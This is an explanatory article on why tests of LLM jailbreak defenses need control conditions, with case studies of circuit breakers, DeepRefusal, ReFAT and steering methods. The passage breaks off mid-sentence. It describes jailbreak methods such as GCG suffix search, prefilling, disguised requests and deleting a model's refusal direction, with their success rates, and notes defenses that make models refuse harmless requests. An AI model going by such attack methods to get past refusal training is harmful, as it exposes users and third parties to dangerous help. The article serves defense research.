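# Missing control conditions in tests of jailbreak defenses

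## What does a jailbreak defense claim, and what can a control condition show?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, some of which explains how to make weapons, write malware or defraud people. Developers therefore give their models refusal training, in which they fine-tune the model, or train it further, on a smaller, chosen set of harmful requests paired with refusals. They usually include harmless requests with helpful answers too, because a model fine-tuned only on refusals could learn to refuse everything.

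A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give harmful help that its developer trained it to refuse. Some attackers wrap the request in role-play or disguise it as a different task. Others run a search program until it finds wording, or a string of near-gibberish, that makes the model comply. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes this as a failure of invariance, because the refusal disappears when the surface of the prompt changes, even though the harmful intent stays the same. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) put 100 harmful requests to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with 36 tries for each. The model gave a harmful answer to 8 of the requests when they asked plainly and to 98 when they used templates that disguised the request.

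### Kinds of defense

A jailbreak defense is anything a developer adds to a model, or to the software around it, to make jailbreaks fail. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts defenses by the point at which they act. The title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a survey format in security research.

The simplest jailbreak defense is a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. A system prompt leaves the model itself unchanged, whereas in a fine-tuning defense the developer trains the model further on data meant to make it keep refusing under attack.

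Another group of defenses changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. Each time the model runs, a defender can shift these numbers in a direction associated with refusing, which is called steering. Steering makes the model refuse more often, but according to *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), earlier steering methods made models lose a good deal of general ability as the steering grew stronger. This group overlaps with fine-tuning, because some methods use fine-tuning to change the activations permanently.

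A guardrail is a classifier, separate from the model, that reads the user's input, the model's output or both, and blocks what looks harmful. In another survey titled *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out that an attack on a guarded system succeeds only if it gets past both the guardrail and the model's own refusal training.

### Attack success rate

Nearly all defense papers report attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a response that a judge counts as harmful:

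ASR = requests that yielded a harmful response ÷ requests tested

A lower score is safer. The judge is a person or, in most recent work, another model. It compares the response with the original harmful request, not the disguised prompt, because the disguise may hide what the attacker wanted.

The name "attack success rate" (ASR) is slightly misleading because the metric counts goals achieved rather than successful attempts, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A request that yields a harmful answer only on the fiftieth attempt can count as much as one that yields it on the first. Two ASR figures are therefore comparable only when both systems faced the same requests, equally strong attacks and the same number of attempts, and the judge was equally accurate on both.

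### One table, two claims

The main table of a defense paper usually compares the attack success rate (ASR) of the undefended baseline, which is the original model or system, with the ASR of the defended version. If the ASR falls by a large amount, a reader could conclude that the defended system is safer, or that it is safer because of the proposed mechanism. The table supports the first claim better than the second.

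The claim that the system is safer already generalizes from the prompts in the test to attacks in general. The claim about the mechanism also requires ruling out everything else that changed between the two columns. With a fine-tuning defense, a lot may have changed. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, proposes training a model to refuse even while its existing refusal directions (directions in the activations that are strongly tied to refusing) are switched off. The training data consist of harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers, as in ordinary refusal training. A model that went through the whole procedure has therefore received more ordinary refusal training along with the new treatment.

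The circuit breaker defense shows how easily the two claims can be confused. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two open models so that the activations that accompany harmful text turn away from their original direction, which disrupts the harmful answer. Averaged over ten test conditions, nine of them attacks, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B. Zou and colleagues label the column with the higher figures "Refusal Trained" and write that their method significantly outperforms standard refusal training.

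But that column holds the original models, as Mistral AI and Meta released them. Any refusal training they had took place earlier and on other data. So the table is good evidence that the modified models resisted these attacks better than the released ones, but it doesn't show how much another round of plain refusal training on the new data would have helped. For Llama-3, the new training data included extra refusal examples. When Zou and colleagues removed them, the model became more resistant to attack, though less capable, so those examples, at least, do not explain the fall in successful attacks.

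The problem is older than jailbreaks. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained that researchers too often propose many changes at once and fail to identify which of them produced the gain. In their example, researchers had credited a series of improvements in language modeling to new network designs, until Melis and colleagues traced them to better tuning of the training settings. Lipton and Steinhardt added that removing components one at a time is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method.

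### The two brackets

The table lacks a control condition, which is a version of the model that matches the defended one except for the feature under test. For a fine-tuning defense, this might be the same model given the same data and amount of training, but with the ordinary refusal objective instead of the new one. For an edit to the activations, it might be an edit of equal size in an arbitrary direction. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a check of this kind, in which the model's learned refusal direction controlled refusal but a random direction of matched scale did not.

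With a control in hand, the total gain splits in two:

total gain = [ASR(undefended) − ASR(control)] + [ASR(control) − ASR(defended)]

The equation holds for any control, because ASR(control) appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign and so cancels. The choice of control determines what each bracket measures. If the control shares everything with the defense except the mechanism, the first bracket measures the effect of the rest of the package, and only the second measures the mechanism's effect.

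In an invented example, an undefended model has an ASR of 60%, a control model given ordinary refusal training on the defense's own data has 15%, and the defended model has 10%. Of the total drop of 50 percentage points, 45 came with the refusal training and 5 came from the defense's mechanism. A paper without the control could still truthfully report that its defense cut attack success by five sixths.

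Even those 5 points may be noise. If each figure rests on 100 requests, a common size for such tests, and the two samples are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between 15% and 10% runs from about −4 to +14 points, so the mechanism might contribute nothing. The 45-point difference is too large to be noise at that sample size. A test can therefore include enough requests to show that a defended system is safer, but far too few to show whether the mechanism is the reason.

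The second bracket measures only what the mechanism adds to everything in the control, so it can be small even if the mechanism is effective by itself. Suppose, in the same invented example, that the mechanism without any refusal examples would have brought ASR down to 12%. Then the mechanism and refusal training would each work well alone, and the second bracket would be small because they mostly stop the same attacks.

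The circuit-breaker paper includes an imperfect control for the effect of rerouting a model's activations. Zou and colleagues used the same training data to build a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations without changing them and halts the answer when they look harmful. Averaged over five test conditions, the attack success rate (ASR) was 80.6% for the original Mistral model, 14.3% with the better of two probes and 11.2% for the circuit-breaker model. The ASR was therefore 66.3 points lower with the probe than for the original model, and another 3.1 points lower for the circuit-breaker model. For Llama-3, these differences were 25.8 and 3.7 points. The smaller differences compare two defenses built from the same data, so they don't measure the effect of rerouting on its own. The attackers also did not know about the probe or try to get around it, which probably makes it look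 more effective than it is.

### Untreated patients and placebos

Medicine has dealt with this problem for much longer. A drug trial can compare treated patients with an untreated group to test whether patients who go through the treatment do better. To test whether the drug is the reason, it can compare them with a group that gets a placebo, an identical-looking treatment without the active drug. According to FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), guidance from the US drug regulator, a blinded placebo design controls for patients' expectations, other therapy, subjective elements in the assessment and every other influence except the drug's own action.

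Some trials have all three groups. Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2009), in *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials*, pooled 37 of them, with 2,900 patients. Measured in standard deviations, untreated patients improved by 0.24 over the course of the trial, placebo patients by 0.44 and treated patients by 1.01. Treatment therefore beat no treatment by 0.77, of which 0.20 came with the placebo and 0.57 with the active treatment. The proportions differed greatly between conditions. Placebo patients achieved 23% of the treated patients' improvement in acute pain and 74% in phobia, so a doctor could not have guessed the share for one condition from the average. (The untreated patients knew that they were untreated, which may have made the placebo look better than it was.)

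The undefended model corresponds to the untreated group. The control model corresponds only loosely to the placebo group, because a placebo is inert, while extra refusal training is a real treatment that may account for most of the benefit. A closer parallel is what the FDA guidance calls an add-on study, in which every patient receives the standard therapy, half also receive the new drug, and the other half also receive a placebo. The difference between the halves is the new drug's contribution. Same-data refusal training corresponds to the standard therapy.

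### Who needs the split

Researchers deciding what to build on need the control result most. In the invented example, a team gains 5 points by reimplementing the mechanism and 45 by copying only the training data.

This also matters to anyone who combines defenses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards one at a time on the same open model, Vicuna-7B, against an attack that searched for fluent prompts. Without any safeguard, the ASR was 74%. A guard model, which is a guardrail built from a language model, reduced it to 3%. A method that queries the model on several slightly scrambled copies of the prompt and takes a vote reduced it to 65%. The other five left it between 72% and 75%, which is indistinguishable from no defense. A company that installed all seven and saw a very low ASR could easily credit layering, when the guard model alone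 was responsible for nearly all of the reduction.

Knowing why a defense works also helps predict which attacks it will stop. One of the seven safeguards was a filter that blocks text the model finds improbable. It stopped every prompt that carried a machine-made suffix of odd characters and none of the 100 fluent ones. Anyone who knew that the filter worked by spotting improbable text could have predicted both results. Similarly, if a defense owes its gain to extra refusal training, we should expect it to share the weaknesses of refusal training, whatever the mechanism is called. An attack re-tuned to the defended model is likely to exploit them.

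A company that only wants to run a safer chatbot can often do without splitting the total gain into its sources. It needs to know whether the whole system, as installed, resists the attacks it will meet without unacceptable side effects. The total gain is the right measure of that resistance, provided that someone attacks the assembled system. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that jailbreak defenses can lower task performance, increase refusals of harmless requests and raise running costs. These side effects also need to be measured on the whole system. Separate tests of Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards suggested that the full stack would refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but it refused 83%.

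## What do defense papers compare themselves with?

Researchers differ widely in what they test alongside their own defense. Five papers from 2025 and 2026 illustrate the range, but they are too few to show how common each practice is.

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, fine-tuned models to give long refusals containing a neutral overview of the topic, the refusal itself and an ethical reason. They wanted to defend against attackers who have a copy of the model's weights and delete the refusal direction from them. This threat differs from a jailbreak prompt, but it calls for the same controls. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning*, trained models to write an assessment of the user's intent before answering.

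In *FineSteer*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) steered the activations and left the weights unchanged. They computed a separate steering vector for each request and added a gate to keep harmless requests unsteered. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also left the weights unchanged. Their software tracks how widely the model spreads its attention while writing, and it shrinks or reverses one layer's change to the activations when the spread grows. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* describes the training method that teaches a model to refuse without using the refusal directions it already has.

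In their main experiments, these five teams and Zou and colleagues, who introduced circuit breakers in 2024, made the following comparisons:

| Paper | Undefended model | Rival defenses | Same-data refusal training | Mechanism-off version | Simple prompt or classifier | Attack aimed at the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Yes | One | No | No | Two probes | Yes, but not at the probes |
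| Abu Shairah and colleagues | Yes | None | No | No | No | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | Two | Nearly | Yes | Three prompts | Yes |
| Weng and colleagues | Yes | Six | No | In part | No | No |
| Dang and colleagues | Yes | Seven | Not applicable (no training) | In part | No | No |
| *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* | Yes | Four | Refusal training, apparently on other data | In part | No | Yes |

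Only Yang and colleagues came close to same-data refusal training. They trained one version without the written assessment but kept the rest of the training, including the reworded harmful requests and the harmless examples. Across the plain requests and 23 sets of reworded ones, their figures for attack success rate (ASR) on Mistral-7B average 41% for the undefended model, 4.5% without the assessment and 0.5% for the full defense. The assessment, which is the proposed mechanism, therefore accounts for about 4 of the 41 points. On Llama-3.1-8B the three averages are 11%, 4.5% and 0.5%, so the assessment accounts for 4 points out of 10.

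GCG is an attack that uses the model's gradients to search for a string of characters that makes the model comply. On Mistral, it succeeded on 88% of requests without the assessment and on 38% with it. Almost all of the protection against GCG came with the assessment, whereas most of the protection against the reworded requests came with the training data.

Yang and colleagues also tried a defense without training, adding instructions to the user's message that told the original model to check the request first. The best of three such prompts brought the 24-set average on Mistral down to 3.8%, compared with 13.4% for a circuit-breaker version of the same model. The new method's gain is therefore 13 points over the rival defense but only 3 over the prompt. The prompt may have had drawbacks, since Yang and colleagues didn't try it against GCG or the other two search attacks and left it out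 of their table of general abilities.

Abu Shairah and colleagues made no comparison of this kind. After the attack on its weights, the original Llama-2-7B refused 21% of harmful requests, and the version with long refusals refused 93%. They rightly recomputed the attack for the defended model. They attribute the difference to long refusals spreading the refusal signal over many directions, so that deleting one does little damage. But the defended model had also been fine-tuned on 4,289 harmful requests and 5,711 harmless ones, and the original had not. To test their explanation, they would need to fine-tune a third model on the same 10,000 requests with ordinary short refusals and attack it too.

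The steering papers contain partial controls. Weng and colleagues replaced their tailored vectors with one fixed vector and kept the gate. They tested this version on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, against ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites a harmful request and hides it inside another task. ReNeLLM succeeded on 96% of requests without a defense, 12% with the fixed vector and 3% with the tailored ones. (These figures are 100% minus the paper's reported share of attacks blocked.) So ordinary steering with a gate achieved 84 of the 93 percentage points of reduction. The gate also preserved accuracy on school mathematics problems, which fell from 95% to 34% without it.

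### Rival defenses as controls

A comparison with rival defenses helps a company decide which one to install. It gives little information about why one did better, because published defenses usually differ in training data, settings and the number of parameters trained, and sometimes in the starting model.

Zou and colleagues compared their circuit-breaker version of Mistral-7B with R2D2, an earlier Mistral model trained to resist GCG. R2D2 had a slightly lower attack success rate under GCG itself (7.8% compared with 11.2%) but a much higher average rate over all ten test conditions (31.7% compared with 9.8%). But R2D2 differed in its training data, objective and fine-tuning history, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 22-point gap came from rerouting activations.

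Training data alone can affect how well a defense works. One experiment in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* kept the mechanism and changed only the responses in the training set. The ASR was 46.8% lower with responses the model had written itself than with ready-made ones. (This could mean a fall of 46.8 percentage points or a relative fall, which would amount to only a point or two.) Most earlier methods of this type used ready-made responses, so comparing against them mixes the effect of the data with the effect of the mechanism.

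The results for a competing defense also depend on who runs it. Weng and colleagues and Dang and colleagues both tested CAST, a method that steers only when the activations meet a preset condition, on Qwen2.5-7B against the ReNeLLM attack. Without a defense, ReNeLLM had ASRs of 96% and 97% respectively. With CAST switched on, it succeeded on no requests in Weng and colleagues' test and on 99% in Dang and colleagues' test. The two teams may have used different CAST settings, prompts or judges. Their tests certainly differed, because a role-play attack on the undefended model succeeded on 75% of requests in the first paper and 8% in the second. A new defense could look like a large advance over CAST or no advance at all, depending on which team had set CAST up.

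Researchers sometimes reuse published results for rival defenses instead of running those defenses themselves. Yang and colleagues took their figures for search attacks on other defenses from the circuit-breaker paper by Zou and colleagues, who had tested Llama-3-8B, whereas Yang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B. To judge whether attacks succeeded, Yang and colleagues relied on the classifier Llama Guard, while Zou and colleagues used the classifier from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks, and checked its verdicts by hand.

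A competing defense is a better control when researchers equalize some of the differences between it and their own. AlphaSteer, another steering method, normally learns from 12,000 harmless requests when to leave a request alone. Weng and colleagues trained it and the gate in their own method, FineSteer, on 2,000 each. On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on school mathematics was then 55% with AlphaSteer and 94% with FineSteer, whereas both had scored 95% with the full data. The matched test supports the specific claim that FineSteer needs less data, which the full-data test did not show.

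Studies of attacks have the same problem. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026), Wei, Li and colleagues object that earlier work on models that read images reworded the harmful request and added an image at the same time, so either change could have caused the jailbreak. When they kept the wording fixed and added only an image, even a blank one raised one model's jailbreak rate by 28%.

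### How circuit breakers work

After the circuit-breaker paper came out in June 2024, a critic challenged its comparisons. The researchers then ran one of the missing tests, and the critic examined the result.

Zou and colleagues call their training method representation rerouting. It uses two sets of text. The first contains harmful requests and answers written by an uncensored model. The second, the retain set, contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama-3 would normally refuse the harmful requests, so for that model the researchers included some harmful answers without the requests. This let the training target the activations behind harmful text instead of those behind a refusal.

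The training software keeps one copy of the original model frozen and adds adapters to another. Adapters are small sets of extra weights, and here they are the only weights that training changes. At each step both copies read the same harmful text, and the software compares their activations at layers 10 and 20. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

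rerouting loss = max(0, cosine similarity of original and new activations)

Training reduces this loss by turning the new activations away from the old ones. Once they are at right angles, the loss is zero and doesn't push them any further apart.

Both copies also read text from the retain set. There, training penalizes any change at all:

retain loss = distance between original and new activations

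At step t of T, the software minimizes a weighted sum, in which α is a constant that sets the overall strength:

total loss = α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with the two losses weighted equally. Zou and colleagues trained for 150 steps with 16 examples per step, which took 20 minutes on a single graphics processor.

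If the method works as intended, a jailbreak may still get the model to begin a harmful answer, but the activations then move away from those that would continue it, and the text becomes meaningless. To check this, Zou and colleagues started a harmful answer for the model and found that the activations changed sharply from layer 10 onward, often before the model had written a word of its own. This is good evidence that training changed the activations as planned, but it doesn't show that ordinary refusal training on the same data would have stopped fewer attacks. The main table doesn't include that comparison.

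The paper's ablations, which are tests with one component changed or removed, also lack a mechanism-off version. In one group, the researchers pushed the activations toward random targets instead of turning them at right angles. On Llama-3, one of these variants had an average ASR of 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the final method, and two others failed to train. On Mistral, two variants with random targets had lower ASRs than the final method (2.8% and 6.1%, compared with 7.0%) but somewhat lower general ability. All of these versions still rerouted the activations, and none used an ordinary refusal objective to train the model on the harmful requests.

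Other ablations suggest that the training data account for part of the protection. When Zou and colleagues left out the examples with deleted requests, the average ASR for Llama-3 rose from 2.5% to 5.8%. They also trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm and found that protection depended largely on how closely the test requests resembled the training data.

### The dispute over probes

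Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher whom Zou and colleagues thank for feedback, estimated a 70% chance that a much simpler method, a carefully built linear probe, would match or beat circuit breakers with the same training data and tests. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

Zou and colleagues then added their two probes to the paper. The probes checked every token, or word fragment, of an answer, and a single flagged token caused the answer to be replaced with a refusal. They set the threshold so that the probe would stop about as many harmless conversations as the circuit-breaker model refused, which kept either method from scoring better by refusing more.

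Averaged over five test conditions, the attack success rate with the linear probe was 19.0% on Mistral and 9.0% on Llama-3, compared with 11.2% and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The probe did much better than the older baselines, including R2D2, which averaged 30.7% over the same conditions. A probe with two small hidden layers came closer to circuit breakers and beat them in two of the five conditions on Mistral.

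Roger spent a day running experiments with the released code, found the linear probes reasonable and accepted that the prediction had been wrong. A small mistake in the code gave the probes less training data than rerouting got, but correcting it made little difference.

Roger also found, in informal trials, that the finished Llama-3 model's most common behavior by far was to refuse from the start. The paper's opening figure suggests instead that the model breaks off in the middle of a harmful answer. A model with strong refusal training would also be expected to refuse from the start, so this behavior doesn't help much in telling the two explanations apart.

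One of the two controls still missing was ordinary adversarial training on the new dataset, in which the model practices refusing harmful requests while an attack tries to make it comply. Roger thought this would produce much better models than the paper's baselines, but gave an 80% chance that it would do worse than rerouting and a 60% chance that it would do worse than the probes. These were guesses, and the earlier one about probes had just turned out to be wrong.

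Another participant in the discussion proposed the other control, which addressed the number of trainable parameters. The participant pointed out that rerouting could adjust adapters throughout the model's first 21 layers, while a linear probe could adjust only one weight for each number in a single layer's activations. Rerouting might have performed better because it had more parameters to adjust. The control would be a model with the same adapters plus a classification head, a small final component that labels text as harmful or harmless. Training would keep the retain loss but replace the rerouting loss with a penalty for wrong labels.

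This control would use the same data, adapters and protection of normal behavior as circuit breakers, and differ only in what training does with harmful text. If it stopped as many attacks, the extra parameters would be enough to explain rerouting's lead over the linear probe. If it stopped fewer, there would be stronger evidence that rerouting itself helps. Roger tried a classifier with adapters and got worse results than with the linear probe, perhaps because the larger classifier overfit its training examples. But that attempt was not the proposed control, because it omitted the retain loss, which might have prevented the overfitting. Roger also had not searched long for good settings.

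### Equal tuning effort

The dispute also shows how much a baseline's performance depends on the effort put into it. Roger found that a probe did much better when it scored an answer by its most suspicious token than when it averaged over all tokens. If Zou and colleagues had used the average, the probe would have looked weak and rerouting would have appeared to add far more than it did.

The researchers put a lot of work into rerouting. They tried several loss functions, adjusted the weighting during training, set α separately for each model and revised the training examples. Roger expected that probes would perform as well as rerouting if they received equal effort, including better data, combinations of layers and other losses.

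If researchers tune only the defense, its measured advantage over the control includes the benefit of tuning. They can put equal effort into tuning the defense and the control by fixing a budget in advance. For example, they might allow 20 configurations for each, choose the best of each with the same validation attacks and the same limit on refusals of harmless requests, and report how much the results varied.

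Ablations need the same care. Dang and colleagues removed four components of their defense one at a time and left the other settings unchanged. Without the step that puts the attention signal on a common scale, the average ASR on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 3% to 59%, nearly the undefended model's 62%. The scaling step clearly matters with those settings. But they had chosen the threshold and intervention strength for a scaled signal, and retuning both for the unscaled one might have kept some of the protection.

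In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, the researchers saved versions of their own defense during training and, for each model, picked the one with the lowest ASR on 50 held-out requests. For the rival defenses, they used published models or the recommended settings. One rival, a form of refusal training that teaches the model to recover after a harmful opening, had an average ASR of 11.1% over five models, compared with 1.6% for the new method.

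Most of that 9.5-point gap comes from one model, Gemma2-9B. Refusal training lowered its ASR only from 47.5% to 39.6%, but brought the other four models down to between 2.2% and 9.0%. On Gemma2-9B, the training did not change the results for two of the six attacks or for either set of harmless requests, although accuracy on general tests fell by 16 points. The recommended settings may have been wrong for that model. Without Gemma2-9B, the average ASR is 4.0% for refusal training and 0.9% for the new method, a gap of about 3 points.

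## Would ordinary refusal training on the same data have done as well?

Refusal training with another team's recipe is a loose control. A tighter one applies refusal training to a second copy of the starting model, using the same examples the researchers gathered for their defense, so that only the new mechanism is missing.

Defenses that involve fine-tuning nearly always train the model on new examples of refusing, and different teams often take these from the same dataset. Zou and colleagues released about 5,000 harmful requests along with circuit breakers. Yang and colleagues built their training set from 4,994 of them, and *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* describes training on 5,000. One method adds a written assessment of the request and the other removes refusal directions, but both give the model thousands of extra examples of refusing.

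### DeepRefusal and its controls

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran this control for a defense called DeepRefusal. They had observed that jailbreak prompts weaken a model's activations along the refusal direction. DeepRefusal imitates this by randomly deleting the direction during training, so the model must learn to refuse without relying on it.

To find the direction, the researchers average the model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other. They do this at every layer and at several token positions, which gives many candidates. They keep the candidate that best passes two tests: adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it should make the model answer harmful ones. During training, the software removes it as follows:

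new activations = h − r(r · h)

Here h stands for the activations at one layer and token, and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The product r · h measures how far h points along r, and the subtraction removes the part of h that lies along r. The software chooses each layer with probability p, then each token within a chosen layer with probability p. Xie and colleagues set p to 0.5, so on average it removes the direction in a quarter of the possible places. It does this only during training, not when the finished model is in use.

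In DeepRefusal's second component, some training examples contain a harmful request followed by the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model learns to stop and refuse. This prepares it for prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer.

The training set contains 2,000 harmful requests from the circuit-breaker data, 4,000 ordinary conversations and 500 examples meant to limit refusals of harmless requests. Xie and colleagues trained two controls on the same set, one with plain refusal training and one with refusal training that included the harmful prefixes. The second control is identical to DeepRefusal except that p is set to 0, which turns off direction removal.

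These controls matter most clearly under an attack that presents the harmful request as a programming task. On Llama-2-7B, its attack success rate (ASR) was 49.0% for the original model, 0.4% after plain refusal training and 0.0% with DeepRefusal. Refusal training alone therefore achieved about 99% of the reduction. Without the middle figure, the whole reduction would have seemed to come from direction removal.

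The same attack had an ASR of 87.1% on the original Llama-3-8B, 58.8% after refusal training, 46.7% with the prefixes added and 0.2% with the full method. Refusal training accounts for 28 points of this 87-point drop, the prefixes for 12 and direction removal for 47.

The share of DeepRefusal's benefit that refusal training achieves also varies between attacks on the same model. When the attacker had access to Llama-2's activations and deleted the refusal direction, the ASR was 90.4% for the original model, 73.3% after refusal training and 36.9% with DeepRefusal. Refusal training therefore achieved only about a third of DeepRefusal's reduction.

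### Splitting the credit between two components

For Llama-3-8B, Xie and colleagues also trained a version with direction removal but no prefixes. They reported it in a separate table from the two controls. Put together, the results form a two-by-two design, in which each component is present or absent (all figures are ASR in percent):

| Attack on Llama-3-8B | Original model | Refusal training only | Plus prefixes | Plus direction removal | Plus both |
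|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming task | 87.1 | 58.8 | 46.7 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| Prefilling | 86.8 | 82.7 | 3.0 | 83.7 | 0.4 |
| Deleting the refusal direction | 92.5 | 83.5 | 77.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| GCG | 24.0 | 62.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 2.0 |

Each component provides nearly all of the protection against the attack it imitates. Training on harmful prefixes stops prefilling, while direction removal does not help against it. Direction removal stops an attacker who deletes the direction, an attack against which training on prefixes barely helps. How much the mechanism contributes therefore depends on the attack, even for a single model.

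GCG, the gradient-based search attack, is the odd case. Adding only the prefixes or only direction removal lowers its ASR from 62% to 50%, but adding both lowers it to 2%. Whichever we add first therefore accounts for 12 points of the drop, and the other accounts for 48. Xie and colleagues took the prefixes out of the full method, saw GCG's ASR rise to 50% and concluded that the prefixes help against GCG. That is correct, but leaving out direction removal instead has the same effect.

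Statisticians call this an interaction. For two components it is:

interaction = drop from both − (drop from prefixes alone + drop from direction removal alone)

The result also tells us how much more a component contributes when it comes last than when it comes first. In percentage points, starting from the model with refusal training only:

| Attack | Direction removal, added first | Direction removal, added last | Prefixes, added first | Prefixes, added last | Interaction |
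|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming task | 53.6 | 46.5 | 12.1 | 5.0 | −7.1 |
| Prefilling | −1.0 | 2.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 | 3.6 |
| Deleting the refusal direction | 83.5 | 77.5 | 5.8 | −0.2 | −6.0 |
| GCG | 12.0 | 48.0 | 12.0 | 48.0 | 36.0 |

A negative interaction means that the components stop some of the same attacks. The large positive interaction for GCG means that each component depends on the other. This may be because GCG can succeed either by forcing a compliant opening or by weakening the refusal direction, so when only one is blocked, the search can still succeed through the other.

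Averaging the two orders would give each component 30 of the 60 points, but adding one component never improved a model by 30 points. Reporting all four versions is more useful.

Xie and colleagues tested GCG on only 100 requests. If we treat the four results as independent samples, the 95% interval for the interaction runs from about 19 to 53 points, so the interaction is very unlikely to be due to the choice of requests. The 12-point effect of either component alone is much less certain, with an interval from about −2 to 26. The pattern also doesn't depend on a lucky starting point for the search. When the researchers repeated GCG with three random seeds, ASR averaged 62% for refusal training, 50% with prefixes and 3% for DeepRefusal.

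Another experiment varied p and kept everything else fixed, including the prefixes. As p rose from 0 to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, GCG's ASR fell from 50% to 34%, 22% and 2%, and the programming attack's ASR fell from 46.7% to 14.0%, 0.8% and 0.0%. This steady decline is good evidence that direction removal lowers ASR on Llama-3 more than the data alone do, although the model also refused more harmless requests as p rose.

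The figures for p = 0.5 don't match the main results for DeepRefusal, which should describe the same model. The ASR under deletion of the refusal direction is 3.3% in one table and 0.2% in the other, and two other attacks differ by 0.2 and 0.4 points. Xie and colleagues don't explain the mismatch, but they may have trained or tested the model twice. The differences are trivial compared with a gap of 48 points, but they would matter for a claim based on a gap of 2 or 3 points.

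The results for Llama-3 don't carry over to other models either. On Gemma-7B, GCG's ASR was 46% for the original model, 40% after refusal training, 2% with the prefixes and 0% with DeepRefusal. Because the prefixes had already stopped nearly all the attacks, adding direction removal could lower the ASR by only 2 more points.

### A control that did worse than the original

Under GCG, plain refusal training made Llama-3 much easier to attack, raising the ASR from 24% to 62%. With DeepRefusal it was 2%. The total gain of 22 points then splits into:

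22 = (24 − 62) + (62 − 2) = −38 + 60

A 60-point improvement is attributed to the mechanisms, although the finished model is only 22 points safer than the original model. So a control does not always reduce the improvement attributed to a mechanism. Similarly, on Llama-2 under prefilling, refusal training raised the ASR from 30.1% to 64.5%, and adding the prefixes lowered it to 0.2%.

The 22-point difference is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to install DeepRefusal. The meaning of the 60-point difference depends on the quality of the control, because a control that damages the model makes any defense compared with it look better.

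Other teams have run refusal training on Llama-3-8B and attacked it with GCG, and their results differ widely.

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReFAT, the method DeepRefusal builds on. Like DeepRefusal, ReFAT removes the refusal direction while training the model to refuse, but it recalculates the direction every four training steps. The control was ordinary refusal training on the same 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless requests and 150 borderline examples, with the probability of removal set to 0. On Llama-3, the control left GCG's ASR about the same as the original model's (28.3% against 27.1%), while ReFAT lowered it to 13.3%.

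*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger form of refusal training. Each example contained a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer. Training pushed the model toward the refusal and away from the harmful answer, and on harmless conversations it penalized any departure from the original model's predictions. The GCG attack's success rate on Llama-3 fell from 19.7% to 3.9%, and the model still answered every harmless request in the test.

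| Refusal training of Llama-3-8B | GCG's ASR before (%) | GCG's ASR after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, plain refusals | 24.0 | 62.0 |
| Xie and colleagues, with harmful prefixes | 24.0 | 50.0 |
| Yu and colleagues, plain refusals | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, with harmful prefixes | 17.5 | 8.5 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, refusals plus a penalty for harmful answers | 19.7 | 3.9 |

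The teams used different requests and judges, so we can't subtract a figure in one row from a figure in another. But the original models start within 10 points of one another, and the trained ones end up between 4% and 62%, so "refusal training" clearly isn't a fixed standard. If Xie and colleagues had used a control as good as the one in the last row, we could have credited very little of DeepRefusal's drop to 2% under GCG to its new components.

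The wording of the refusals may explain part of the difference. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) linked the fragility of refusals in OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, to their repetitive openings. In controlled fine-tuning, more varied openings could make refusals harder to remove by deleting the refusal direction. DeepRefusal seeks the same kind of resistance through a special training procedure, so a stronger control for it would keep the 2,000 requests and vary how the refusals begin.

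### How much did refusal training do in the earlier methods?

ReFAT's control allows the same split on three models. Averaged over the five attacks that Yu and colleagues tried, the ASR was:

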